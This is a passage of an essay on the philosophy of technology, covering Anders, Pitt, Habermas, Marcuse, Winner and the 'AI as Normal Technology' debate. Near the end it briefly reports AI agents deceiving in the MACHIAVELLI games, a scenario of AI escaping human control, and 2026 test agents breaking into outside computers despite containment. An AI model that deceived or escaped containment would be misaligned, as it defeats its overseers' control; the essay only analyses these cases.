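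The king in the fable intends the prince to become unable to walk. This weakens the fable as an argument against the instrumental view, because it could be a story about a ruler who misuses a carriage. Anders needs a case in which the prince buys the carriage for himself, because he likes to travel in comfort, and still becomes unable to walk. He thinks this happened with broadcasting.

Anders gives the example of watching a religious service on television, a use that looks entirely good. The viewers want to take part, but according to Anders they only consume a picture of the service, which is nearly the opposite. A more reverent programme would not help, because a television sends pictures in only one direction. He concludes that devices "determine their use by virtue of their fixed structure and function" and thereby shape how their users live.

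Anders finds similar effects throughout the home. When a family sits in front of a television instead of around a table, its members face the screen rather than one another and talk only by accident. Couples who stroll beside the Danube with a portable radio listen to a third person instead of each other. People who listen all day lose the ability to speak for themselves, much as the prince lost the ability to walk. Anders also thinks that broadcasting made mass rallies of Hitler's kind unnecessary, because millions of people who hear the same programme in separate rooms will come to resemble one another without meeting. He calls each of these people a mass hermit and notes that they pay for the equipment themselves.

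Anders makes two claims here without separating them. The first, which is hard to deny, is that a device's design makes some uses easy and others impossible, and has effects that no user chose. The second is that these effects outweigh anything the users do, and he supports it mostly with anecdotes. One is a newspaper report about two small children whom social workers found abandoned in a London house with hardly any food and an expensive new television. This is a case of neglect, and the television may have had little to do with it. The religious service is not a clear case either, because a bedridden viewer who could never have gone to church has surely gained something.

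Anders later qualified his view. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, quotes a preface where Anders says television pictures from Vietnam opened the eyes of millions of Americans and set off a protest that helped to end the killing. He still thought such images were worse than perceiving reality, but better than nothing. This is a large concession, because the Vietnam pictures reached people through the same one-way screen as the religious service, so the difference must have come from what the broadcasters chose to show.

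Anders has an answer to the objection that someone who dislikes the effects of television can leave it switched off. He argues that the distinction between means and ends suits single actions and isolated mechanical operations, but not a life as a whole, because devices form a system and this system is the world in which people make choices. Suppose that a town's shops have moved to the ring road because most customers now drive. A family can still refuse to buy a car, but refusing will not bring the old shops back. This seems to be the strongest part of his argument, since it explains how people can end up with an arrangement that none of them wanted. It does not show that they are stuck with it, because the town could run a bus or change its planning rules. Anders says little about such collective choices.

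### The Promethean gap

Anders thinks people are less and less able to understand what their devices do, though such understanding might still let them govern the devices well. He argues that some human faculties can expand further than others. Over the past two centuries, the power to make things has grown enormously, while the powers to imagine, to feel and to take responsibility have stayed roughly where they were. He calls this distance the Promethean gap, after the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire for human beings. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, lists the main forms Anders gives it: gaps between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between a manufactured device and the human body.

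A bomber crew may know quite exactly how many deaths to expect, but Anders thinks they cannot feel anything in proportion to the number, so the horror that would stop most of them from killing one person with their hands does not stop them from killing a hundred thousand from the air. More information would not close this gap.

Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* illustrates this with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who flew in support of the attack on Hiroshima and carried out his part as calmly as any other task. But Eatherly later spoke of his guilt, and his distress was one reason Anders began a long correspondence with him. So the gap cannot be absolute, and Anders did not think it was, since he wanted people to train their moral imagination, which he compared to the spiritual exercises of Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits.

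The instrumental view assumes that users can weigh what they are doing, and that good intentions will therefore lead them to good uses. But if Anders is right, users who cannot imagine the results of their actions may mean well and still do terrible harm. His argument applies only to technologies with very large or very distant effects. A cyclist, for example, can easily imagine what a bicycle can do. The gap is therefore a reason to fear powerful technology, but it does not show that all modern technology is inherently dangerous.

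### Promethean shame

In 1942 Anders visited a museum of technology in California with a companion. He wrote in his diary that when the complicated machines started up, his companion lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders took him to be ashamed of how clumsy his hands were compared with machines that worked so precisely. He called this feeling Promethean shame, the shame people feel when they compare themselves with their products and find themselves inferior. They are ashamed that they were born rather than designed, and that nobody can fit them with spare parts.

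Anders describes a visitor who shakes his head at what a machine can do and feels "highly ill at ease in his creaturely skin", in a passage quoted in Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026). Pride in what people have made would seem more natural, but Anders dismisses as imaginary the visitor who looks at a machine and marvels at how great we are. His account is plausible for visitors who had no hand in building the machine, but its builders may well feel differently. Nosthoff and Maschewski (2019) observe in *The obsolescence of politics* that the producers of digital technology show no sign of Promethean shame.

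One man hiding his hands in a museum is also weak evidence that shame is typical of the age, but Anders knew the feeling from work as well. A worker who falls behind on an assembly line is likely to think that he is too slow, when he could equally think that the line is too fast. This shame matters to domination because people who accept the machine's performance as the proper standard have no reason to contest what it requires of them. The worker in Marcuse's account of scientific management also stops objecting, but he does so because he cannot argue with a measurement, whereas Anders's worker agrees that he is too slow.

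### General MacArthur and the electric brain

Anders's most specific example of people deferring to a machine concerns General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces at the start of the Korean War. In Fuchs's version, MacArthur fed data into a computer to calculate whether the United States should intervene in Korea, whereas Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* says that his superiors took his strategic decisions away from him and gave them to an "electronic brain". Both versions make the same philosophical point, that the machine could process only what people could count and so reduced human deaths and the devastation of countries to "figures of profit or loss".

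The history does not support either version. President Truman decided to intervene in June 1950, with advice from his military chiefs. After China entered the war, MacArthur wanted to attack Chinese airfields in Manchuria, as Forces News recounts, and Truman dismissed him in April 1951. The second version is therefore right that MacArthur was overruled, but an elected president overruled him. There seems to be no good evidence that a computer settled either question.

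Such a story was easy to believe at the time. *EMSIAC Wars* (Ryder, 2020) describes a January 1950 *Time* cover that showed a computer as a naval officer giving orders. The paper is mainly about Bernard Wolfe's novel *Limbo* (1952), in which people blame two war computers for a third world war, although humans had built the computers and chosen to obey them.

Wolfe's invented case arguably suits Anders better than the Korean one. Elsewhere in the first volume, Anders writes that people have built computers as creatures onto which they can push responsibility, so that they can stand by and wash their hands. People can do this even if the machine decides nothing, as long as they treat its output as a decision and stop asking who made it. In the Korean case, everyone knew that Truman had dismissed MacArthur, and those who were angry about it knew whom to blame.

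### The bomb

The bomb is Anders's most extreme case, and he denies that it is a means at all. People choose a means to achieve an end, which is supposed to be worth more than whatever the means destroys. But in a passage that Pollman quotes, Anders writes of the bomb that "even its smallest effect would already be greater than any human end". Taken literally, this is false of the smallest nuclear weapons, which armies designed for use against troops in the field. It is much more convincing about an exchange of hydrogen bombs, which might leave nobody alive to benefit from any purpose it served. On the instrumental view, we should ask whether the purpose is good or bad, but no purpose would be good enough to justify such an exchange.

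Anders also argues that a state uses the bomb merely by having it. A state with hydrogen bombs threatens everyone within their range for as long as it has them, whereas an unfired rifle in a locked cupboard may trouble nobody. Even if the state's leaders are decent and sincerely promise restraint, the people under threat depend on that restraint lasting and on the next leaders being decent too. They are like the slave with the kindly master, who has a complaint even though the master has done nothing to him. This is one of Anders's best arguments, and he reaches it by considering the weapon itself, without any theory of republican liberty.

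Anders then stretches the point too far. In *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II*, he claims that every weapon ever produced has also been "effectively used". If possession counts as use, this is true by definition and is no evidence about whether people can refrain from using a weapon. If use means use in battle, it is false, since no state has ever dropped a hydrogen bomb on an enemy. Anders considers poison gas as a possible exception and replies that armies found it unusable in 1918 only because it endangered their own troops. But the European powers kept large stocks of gas throughout the Second World War and did not use them on the battlefield, largely because each side feared retaliation.

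### One machine

Anders had already argued that politics now takes place within a situation the bomb has created, and that people are wrong to picture the bomb as one object within the political situation. In the second volume, published in 1980, he extends this argument to technology as a whole. He writes that technology has become the "subject of history" and that human beings are merely "co-historical", which seems to mean that they are present while history happens but no longer make it. He calls this condition technocracy, although he does not mean a government of experts.

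Anders starts his argument with machines that make other machines. He dates the first real industrial revolution from when this became the normal way to produce machines. From then on, a long chain of machines made parts and tools for further machines, and people had a place only at its two ends, as inventors and consumers. Consumption keeps the chain moving, so industry has to create demand for its goods through advertising. Anders has the workers of an imaginary country say a more honest version of the Lord's Prayer, "Give us this day our daily hunger".

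Every machine in the chain also depends on the others for power, parts and materials. Anders infers that machines tend to grow together into a single one, the total machine, and he sometimes describes this as the machines' dream. He is right about how much machines depend on one another, as a long power cut shows. But machines have no wish to merge. Companies and governments connect them, usually to save money or gain more control, and could sometimes have reasons to keep them apart.

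Finally, Anders argues that people in the third industrial revolution believe they must do whatever is technically possible: "What can be made must be made". His main evidence is that states built enough weapons to destroy humanity many times over, which no military need could explain.

Anders had campaigned against the Vietnam War without much hope, and he admits that the North Vietnamese victory contradicted his conviction that technocracy had already won. He then argues that the victory changed little, because American supremacy was unaffected and the victors had still not recovered by 1978. This may be a fair description of 1978, but he would presumably have counted an American victory as confirmation too, so the outcome of a war could not test his claim about who makes history.

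### Bugging devices

Anders makes a narrower argument in "The Obsolescence of Privacy", a 1958 essay that Nosthoff and Maschewski discuss at length. He argues that a society that allows itself to use bugging devices gets into the habit of treating people as beings whom anyone may expose. Once the devices are in routine use, he writes, "the main precondition of totalitarianism has been established and totalitarianism is achieved". He adds that this happens under any political or economic system, and that nothing is more misleading than to call machines morally neutral.

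The first half of the quoted sentence is much more convincing than the second. A police force that can listen to any home has power over the people in it even when it isn't listening, because they have to live as if it might be. This is domination in the full sense, and the device made it possible. But a country can meet a precondition of totalitarianism without being totalitarian. The same microphones are less dangerous where the police must persuade an independent judge before they listen, and where voters can remove the government that appointed the police chief. Anders would probably answer that getting used to surveillance wears such protections away, since he predicts that people will come to see privacy as an excuse for hiding something illicit, and that the ideal citizen will happily help to expose himself.

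Nosthoff and Maschewski contrast this with the views of Michal Kosinski, a Stanford psychologist who found that an algorithm given 150 of a person's Facebook likes could judge that person better than close relatives could. Kosinski regards technologies as neutral, like a knife. Nosthoff and Maschewski treat him as typical of Silicon Valley, but they also report that he makes one exception, for machine learning, which supports Anders's view.

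### What he exaggerates and why

Anders said openly that he exaggerated. In the introduction to the first volume he compares his method to a microscope, which misrepresents an object's size so that people can see it. Some dangers are so familiar or so large that people would not notice them if they were described accurately. The Promethean gap gives him another reason to exaggerate, since on his account readers can accept a correct death toll and feel nothing. He was also in a hurry, remarking that "Warnings after the fact are stupid," and he wrote much of his work on nuclear weapons to raise an alarm.

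These are respectable reasons, but they leave readers to work out which claims he would have defended if questioned. It probably helps to check whether he describes a mechanism. Anders explains how a carriage could leave a prince unable to walk, how possessing a bomb threatens people even without an explosion, and how machines come to depend on one another, and he surely meant all of this. When he writes that listeners can no longer speak or that totalitarianism is already achieved, he is exaggerating a tendency by presenting it as complete.

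This rule does not cover everything Anders wrote. In the preface to the second volume, he calls the technocratic stage of history "definitive and irrevocable". He appears to have meant it, since he explains at some length why he does not consider the phrase arrogant. Yet in 1964 he had written an open letter to Klaus Eichmann, the son of the Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, in which he said that the whole world was turning into a machine but that technological totalitarianism had not yet arrived and people could still resist it. His mood changed over the next fifteen years, but it is hard to know what else did.

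### Heidegger and the charge of nostalgia

Anders thought that Heidegger's philosophy only seemed to deal with concrete life. In a footnote to the second volume he remarks that *Being and Time* leaves out hunger, sex and the economy, and that Heidegger had turned "care" into a melancholy feature of human existence at a time when the real care in a capitalist economy was to keep production going. The joke's serious point is that Heidegger discusses tools without asking who has to sell them or who will go hungry if nobody buys them.

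He also objected to Heidegger's detachment. In the preface he recalls a famous philosopher, "mean-spirited" and "speculatively grandiose", who had warned him more than fifty years earlier not to desert into practice, and who is almost certainly Heidegger. Anders did so anyway. He put the second volume aside for most of two decades to campaign against nuclear weapons and the war in Vietnam, because he thought it a luxury to philosophise about the danger when he could be helping to reduce it.

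Anders stayed close to his teacher, Heidegger, in other respects. Fuchs quotes him as saying that to be, today, is to be raw material, which is nearly Heidegger's idea of standing-reserve. But Anders wrote about what devices do to people, rather than how things appear to them, as Heidegger did. In his view, one device can therefore be worse than another, and he came to argue that people should judge products one by one and refuse some of them.

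This is also his main defence against the charge of nostalgia. According to Fuchs, he opposed both blind faith in progress and general suspicion of technology, and wanted to find the point at which a "yes" to technology turns into doubt or a "no". Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* similarly maintains that he never objected to artifice itself, since he believed that humans have always needed it to survive. He objected to products that exceed any human need. This defence is convincing for his opposition to the bomb, which can't be explained by fondness for older weapons. It is less convincing for his essay on television, where he does seem to miss the family table and the music people used to play at home.

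### Determinism and capitalism

Anders calls technology the subject of history, so critics could easily take him for a technological determinist, as Lotz took Marcuse. *Technological Totalitarianism* rejects the label because Anders never excuses the people who go along with the machines. Fuchs also rejects it and reads Anders as holding that society and technology shape each other.

The best reply to the charge of determinism is in Anders's own wording. He says that technology "demands" that people make whatever they can because people generally accept the possible as compulsory. If the demand works only because people accept it, they could refuse it, and his campaigning would make very little sense if they couldn't. But this reading is incompatible with his word "irrevocable", and it weakens his claim that technology is the subject of history, because people who accept the demand are still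 making history, even if they do it thoughtlessly.

Dawsey admires Anders but makes a different criticism, that Anders blames machines for what capitalism does. He asks what has become of competition, profit and class in a theory about a gap that affects everybody. He suggests that the theory may be a fetishism of technology, which attributes to objects a power that belongs to social relations.

Anders said more about capitalism than this implies. Two of his plainest remarks on it are in footnotes to the second volume. In one, he says that producers create demand for profit. In the other, he accuses the heavy industry lobby in the United States of inventing statistics about Soviet weapons in order to sell its own. Fuchs also quotes a passage from the first volume in which Anders says that broadcasting dulls political criticism because everything it shows is a commodity. Anders could also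 point to the Soviet Union, which had abolished private ownership of industry but still built the same bombs.

His general answer is that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class problem of the atom bomb from a proletarian one. That is true of dying in a nuclear war, but not of starting or preventing one, because very few people ever decide whether a country will build such weapons, and some companies earn a great deal from them. Anders has an account of why the people who decide might fail to imagine the results, but no comparable account of why they are the ones who decide. Dawsey's question about who could resist therefore remains open.

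### Readers of 2025 and 2026

Some readers of the new translation think it describes artificial intelligence. Desperado Philosophy singles out the sentence about the visitor who is half afraid of the machine and half ashamed before it, and calls it one of the more perceptive accounts of how people confront generative AI. *On the Soul and Its Discontents* similarly says that people who face ChatGPT, or even a spell checker, go blank and defer to it almost automatically.

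*Technological Totalitarianism* has the most developed argument. It notes that people now use AI systems to write texts, decide job applications, act as therapists and draft laws. These systems excel at speed and scale, so people begin to judge themselves by those standards and conclude that they fall short. Refusing to take part also becomes harder as money and resources flow into the industry. This is a good application of Anders's claim that devices form a system. For example, a single applicant cannot avoid automated screening if every large employer uses it.

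His analysis of broadcasting is harder to apply to AI. Anders objected that radio and television turn people into listeners who never answer, but a chatbot does nothing until its user writes something, and the user can disagree with the reply. The fable of the carriage fits better, because a student who no longer needs to write essays may eventually be unable to write one. Experiments are needed to find out whether people who rely on AI lose such abilities, and Anders offers a reason to run them.

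The Promethean gap may be most useful for understanding automated decisions. Nosthoff and Maschewski note that Cathy O'Neil and Kate Crawford, both critics of algorithms, have called for something close to Anders's moral imagination without mentioning him. The hiring program that marked applicants down for mentioning softball shows why they might want it. A manager who rejects a woman in person has to look at her and give a reason, but one who approves a program to score thousands of applicants sees none of them and can tell anyone who complains that the score came from the computer. Neither manager needs to wish women harm. But a company could close much of this gap without training anyone's imagination, by naming a person who must read the complaints and has the authority to overturn the score.

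## The view that technology is neutral and only its use is good or bad

Most academic philosophers of technology now reject the instrumental view, as Anders did, though it remains common among engineers and the wider public. The arguments for it are stronger than Anders allowed, and the American philosopher Joseph Pitt has given the most thorough recent defence of it.

### Pitt's argument

Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, argues that artefacts do not contain values. He defines valuing something as endorsing one state of affairs over another in a way that motivates action. An engineer who values safety wants fewer bridges to collapse, and therefore adds steel. The bridge has no preference about whether it collapses, so by this definition it does not value safety.

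Pitt challenges anyone who disagrees to find the value in the object. His main example is a set of low bridges on Long Island, which the political theorist Langdon Winner had described as racist because they kept out the buses that black New Yorkers used. In a response that Miller quotes at length in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt imagines looking at a blueprint while someone points to the arrow that marks the height of the bridge. The arrow and the figure for the depth of the roadbed both give distances, and he sees no principled way to tell which is a human value. When he looks at the bridge itself, he sees bricks and pavement, and he asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

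People also disagree about what an object stands for. A university president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players may see it as a step towards a professional career. Pitt asks whose values the stadium embodies, if it embodies any.

The best-known argument for neutrality is that one device can serve opposite ends. Someone can use a knife to peel an orange for a starving person or to kill an innocent one. The knife is the same in both cases, so the moral difference between the acts must come from something else, and the obvious candidate is the person holding it. Marcuse came close to this argument when he granted that a cyclotron could be as useful to a war party as to a peace party.

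Pitt also thinks that people who find values in machines are giving themselves an excuse. "You can't blame the machine," he writes, because you chose to use it. Anders similarly worried about people who hide behind a computer's output, but he did not conclude that the computer was neutral.

### How a design can favour a use

Pitt's demand to see the values is the weakest part of his case. A chemist who examined an unjust law would find only ink and paper, but this does not show that laws are neutral and that only judges can be unjust. We find out what is wrong with a law by asking how it will affect the people who live under it, and we can judge a bridge by its effects on people in the same way.

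The argument from multiple use is stronger, but it also works in reverse. Two drunken quarrels might involve the same sort of people, with a loaded gun within reach in only one. If someone dies only in that one, the difference cannot come from the people. Together with the knife example, this shows that neither a device nor its users determine the outcome alone. Feenberg's essay *On Guns and other Devices* applies this to whole societies, since a country where guns circulate freely is a different place from one that strictly controls them.

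The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek goes further and holds that a gun makes the person carrying it a potential gunman. Miller doubts that experience can establish this. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. But he also quotes Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that he would eventually pull the trigger. Both accounts are believable, so better evidence would be how often people with guns shoot someone, compared with similar people who have none.

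Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, say that critics of neutrality must show that a design, by itself, gives good reason to expect effects in line with some value. Defenders must show that it gives no such reason, and that any pattern in the results comes from the users. This is a demanding standard for defenders, because neutrality is a claim about all technology and one good counterexample would refute it. But Heidegger's claim about the essence of technology is also general, so finding one biased bridge would not be enough to establish it.

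Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, whom Miller quotes, offer the sea dike as a counterexample. A knife's function is to cut, and whether cutting does any good is a separate question. A dike's function is to protect people from floods, which is almost the same as the value it serves, safety. Defenders of neutrality could correctly reply that a dike would protect an occupying army just as well, but someone who knew only the design would still have good reason to expect fewer people to drown.

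Miller gives a more general test. An artefact embodies a value if it has a function that serves that value, needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and has those features for no other reasonable purpose. One of his examples is the city bench with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. The example is imperfect, because bars of the right height also help older people stand up, which would be another reasonable purpose. The furnaces of the Nazi death camps are a much more convincing example. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and, unlike a crematorium for grieving families, did not keep the ashes of different people apart.

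The test is less useful for a device with many purposes. Nearly every feature of a computer has some reasonable purpose besides any sinister one, so the test would rarely show that a computer embodies a value. Miller's argument therefore refutes the claim that no artefact embodies values, but it gives little support to Marcuse or Anders, who worried about industry and broadcasting as a whole.

### Decisions that outlast the people who made them

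Pitt's fallback argument is that technology contains values only in a trivial sense. Suppose engineers find a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling. They have to decide how sure they must be that it is safe, which means weighing money against lives. The ceiling reflects their decision, but all human decisions involve values in this way, so Pitt thinks the critics have discovered nothing special about technology.

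Miller replies that an artefact can keep a decision in force long after people would have decided differently. The original builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to people with disabilities. To make it accessible now, engineers would have to dig up much of it and move the surrounding pipes and cables, which Miller considers practically impossible. Wheelchair users can therefore remain shut out even if nobody who runs the subway today has anything against them. Software can last in the same way. As late as 2016, computers from the 1970s that read eight-inch floppy disks still helped control the American nuclear arsenal.

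This is a serious problem for the instrumental view, because the exclusion would continue even if everyone who used or ran the subway meant well. It is also a small case of entrenchment, where an arrangement becomes very hard to reverse. But a city that cared enough could still spend the money and require every new line to have lifts.

Miller argues that believing technology is neutral is at least as useful to people who want an excuse as denying it. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself as dealing only with technical matters. He later admitted that he had exploited technicians' "often blind devotion" to their tasks, which he attributed to the apparent moral neutrality of technology. So Pitt is right that a gunman should not escape blame by pointing to his gun, but blaming him does not reduce the blame the manufacturer deserves. The worry about excuses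 is not evidence about whether technology is neutral.

### Habermas against Marcuse

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a younger member of the Frankfurt School, defended a subtler kind of neutrality in "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", a 1968 essay replying to Marcuse. He agreed that technical reason had become a political danger, but denied that the fault was in technical reason itself.

The essay depends on a distinction between work and interaction, which Oraldi (2023) explains in detail in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*. Work is action that aims at a result and follows technical rules, and the result shows whether the rules were good. Interaction is communication in which people try to understand one another and treat each other as more than means to an end. A surgeon is working when she removes a tumour, but she and her patient are interacting when they discuss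 whether he wants the operation.

Habermas places technology in the category of work. He follows the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen, who held that people develop technology by transferring the functions of their bodies to tools, one after another. A hammer adds to the strength of the arm, glasses improve eyesight, and a washing machine does a job people used to do by hand. If this is right, technology is "a 'project' of the human species as a whole" and cannot be the project of capitalism or any ruling class. A free society would then have as much use for it as an unfree one.

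This is the basis of his objection to Marcuse's new science. Habermas thinks it was no accident that Marcuse never named any of the new facts this science would establish. As long as people have to live by working on nature, they need knowledge that lets them control it, and he sees no more humane substitute for that knowledge. Treating nature as a partner would mean applying the model of a conversation to something that cannot converse. Feenberg (1996) reports in *Marcuse or Habermas* that Habermas traced the wish for harmony with nature to the "secret hopes" of a whole generation of thinkers, including Adorno and Walter Benjamin.

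Feenberg constructs the best reply for Marcuse, partly from Marcuse's essay on the sociologist Max Weber. He first says that Marcuse never recommended "chatting with nature". Marcuse wanted people to recognise that natural things have their own potentialities, and to take these into account when designing technology.

The more important part of the reply is about efficiency. Engineers can define efficiency formally, as the ratio of a process's output to its input, and that definition would hold in any society. But to calculate the ratio, someone must first decide what counts as an input, what counts as waste, and who has to put up with the waste. Suppose one factory pours its waste into a river and another pays to filter it. If dumping is free, the first factory is more efficient. If the owners have to pay for the damage to fish and drinking water, the second may be. Both calculations are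 correct, so a society that calls the first factory more efficient has already decided not to count the damage to the river.

This defends Marcuse's view of technology well, but not his view of science. The amount of mercury in the river is the same under either calculation, and chemists in a free society would have to measure it in much the same way. So Habermas seems right that Marcuse had no alternative science to offer. The sociologist Ben Agger defended the new science by arguing that Marcuse was closer to Marx and that Habermas's position leads to political reformism. Even if Agger is right, that gives no reason to expect chemistry to be different in a free society.

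Feenberg imagines Habermas answering the argument about efficiency by saying that people apply every principle imperfectly, and that a biased application does not make the principle biased. Feenberg thinks this answer works better for ethics than for technology. Someone can use the principle of equality to criticise a law that applies it badly, but efficiency, defined only as a ratio of output to input, gives no grounds for criticising a factory that poisons a river. Habermas can therefore show only that the formula for efficiency is neutral, and domination always involves more than a formula.

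### Technical reason in politics

Habermas thinks the danger is that technical reasoning spreads to questions people ought to settle by discussion. He calls the resulting outlook technocratic consciousness. On his account, the main task of modern governments has become keeping the economy running. That seems to be a job for experts, so citizens have less and less to discuss. Suppose a health ministry wants to close a small rural hospital. Its officials can calculate the cost of each bed, but not what the country owes to people who live far from a city. If they publish only the cost, they present a political choice as a purely technical one.

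Habermas considered this outlook "less ideological" than older ideologies because it offers no picture of the good life that anyone could dispute, which also makes it harder to resist. He called it a "glassy background ideology", presumably because people look through it without noticing it. He thought it harmed more than the interests of one class, since people who lose the distinction between technical and political questions also lose the means of freeing themselves.

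Much of this comes from Marcuse, who described a society that administers everything. Iijima (2025), in *Habermas' Critique of Marcuse and the Communicative Turn*, reads Habermas's criticism as an attempt to rescue Marcuse's theory. The idea of technocratic consciousness fits that reading well, because it keeps Marcuse's worry about obedience that looks like good sense but drops his claim about Galileo.

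Habermas's position is therefore only partly instrumental. He treats technology as neutral within the sphere of work, but he does not think good intentions, which the health officials may well have, are enough to make it safe. He also does not claim that technology is inherently dominating. His remedy is more public debate, which would not require changing the machines.

That last point is also his main weakness. If technology is neutral in its own sphere, the public has no reason to debate how engineers design it. Feenberg notes that the word "technology" does not appear in the index of *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas's major work. Oraldi thinks separating technology from technical rationality can repair the theory. All human beings may have an interest in controlling water, but a particular dam can still serve landowners better than it serves fishermen. This seems right,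 and it means technology could be a project of the whole species even if no particular technology is neutral.

### Whether an AI agent can have values

Pitt's definition of a value weakens his argument when the artefact is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions. Swoboda and Lauwaert point out that Pitt denied values to bridges because a bridge endorses nothing and makes no decisions. But an agent ranks its options and picks one, and its goal works like a preferred state of affairs. If having values means choosing in this way, some artefacts may have them.

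They hold that an agent embodies honesty only if it contains some representation of honesty and uses it to rank its options. A cash machine reports a customer's balance honestly, but only because its programmers programmed it to display the correct figure, so it does not embody honesty in their sense.

Their evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a test made up of 134 text adventure games that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. Players can often get ahead in these games by lying, stealing or killing. Pan and colleagues trained one agent purely to collect the games' rewards. They gave another an "artificial conscience", a language model, trained on people's moral judgements, that rated how wrong each possible action was. The worse the rating, the less likely the agent was to choose that action. The second agent behaved better than the first in ten of the categories they measured, but worse in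 deception, betrayal and trespassing.

They also tested agents based on the language model GPT-4. When they told an agent to be altruistic and not to lie, steal or harm others, it behaved better in every category except deception, where it was slightly worse. The agent that behaved best overall was also told to ignore the games' achievements.

The first experiment is better evidence against neutrality than the second. The conscience is part of the agent's design, and it gives good reason to expect less killing. The instruction to GPT-4 is closer to a use, since another person could give the same model the opposite instruction. The results for deception are also a problem for Swoboda and Lauwaert, who wanted to show that an agent could embody honesty, among other values. They suggest that white lies may explain the result for the artificial conscience, but did not have the data to check.

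Pitt could still reply that an agent without beliefs or desires does not endorse anything. Swoboda and Lauwaert accept that AI agents may lack both, and claim only that an agent can do ethics in the same sense that it can play chess. The remaining dispute is partly about the word "value". Swoboda and Lauwaert go too far when they say that nobody could align AI with human values if technology were neutral. Engineers could make an agent behave honestly and reliably so, and Pitt could still insist that all the honesty belonged to the engineers.

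The result counts against the claim that technology is dominating in its essence. If designers can build good values into an agent, AI is not neutral, but it is not bound to be dangerous either.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an influential account of AI as a tool, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can and should keep control of AI, and that doing so requires neither drastic political measures nor a technical breakthrough. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society through the same slow institutions as earlier technologies, and that it will not determine its own future. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

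Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of better AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, the process by which people and organisations change how they work. Their main forecast is that diffusion will take decades, even if methods improve very quickly. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, as in medicine.

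They also separate what a system can do from the power it has. A very capable program cannot do much damage if its owners give it few permissions, monitor it and can shut it off. They treat such control as ordinary engineering, with audits and fail-safes, and predict that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument from multiple use to misuse. A persuasive email can be used to advertise shoes or steal passwords, and a model asked to write one lacks the information to distinguish the two cases. They therefore doubt that developers can build a model nobody could misuse, and would put defences elsewhere, such as in email filters. They favour a policy they call resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm from any source. They reject restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, partly because this would concentrate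 power in those companies and leave everyone dependent on their safeguards.

The essay is instrumentalist in that it treats AI as a tool and traces most harm to people and organisations that use it for their own ends. But its position is not a version of Pitt's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power more pressing risks than a rogue superintelligence. They look to regulation and institutions, rather than good intentions, to prevent these harms. They also recommend that people stay in control of AI, which would be unnecessary if AI could never be anything but a tool.

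In a guide to the essay that September, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that a normal technology need not be predictable. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes AI automating its own development and escaping human control. The two groups agreed that a system able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that nobody should yet put AI in charge of critical systems. So Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI is a tool now and expect it to remain one for some time, but they allow that it could stop being one.

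By late 2026, the forecast of slow diffusion had held up fairly well outside software development, where working habits had changed quickly. AI agents had become far more capable than those of early 2025, but most businesses had not reorganised around them. The essay never predicted that capabilities would stall, so the rapid gains on tests do not refute it. However, those gains make it harder to argue from the unreliability of earlier agents, and diffusion could speed up if agents start reorganising businesses themselves.

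Recent events give less support to the claim about control. In 2026, agents at leading AI companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests that were supposed to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that these were ordinary security failures, and that they had recommended tighter permissions and better monitoring. But these companies had more expertise and money than almost any future user will have, and they still gave their agents more access than they realised. A hospital or small bank that buys a similar agent will have to control it better with fewer engineers.

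## The view that technology is political but can be redesigned

Langdon Winner and Andrew Feenberg reject both the instrumental view and the essence claim. They think that a machine's design can favour some people over others, whatever its users intend, but that people could have designed it differently and can often still redesign it. Marcuse had already wanted engineers to build new values into machinery, though he gave few examples. Winner and Feenberg discuss particular machines in some detail, which makes their claims easier to check.

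### Winner's two kinds of political artefact

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) argues that we can judge machines by the forms of power they embody as well as by their efficiency. He thinks the design of a particular device sometimes settles a dispute in a community. In other cases, a whole technology requires a certain kind of political rule, or at least fits one kind much better than others.

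The mechanical tomato harvester is an example of a device that settles a dispute. Researchers at the University of California began developing it in the late 1940s. It cuts the plants, shakes off the fruit and collects it in a single pass. Because it handles tomatoes roughly, breeders produced firmer varieties, which had less taste. The machine saved growers several dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000 and was economical only on large farms. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600, although together they grew more tomatoes than before. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs.

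Winner does not believe that anyone plotted against the small growers. University scientists and large farming businesses had long worked together, and their partnership shaped the direction of the research. A defender of neutrality could answer that the growers lacked money and might have bought and shared a harvester through a cooperative. That might have saved some of them, but it would not have helped the pickers. The university could also have spent public money on a smaller, cheaper machine. Farmworkers' lawyers sued the university for serving a few private interests instead.

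Winner argues that such choices resemble laws because they set the terms on which people will live for a long time. People have the most freedom at the beginning, when they can still decide whether to build something and what features it should have. Later, the choice is hard to undo, as with the New York subway.

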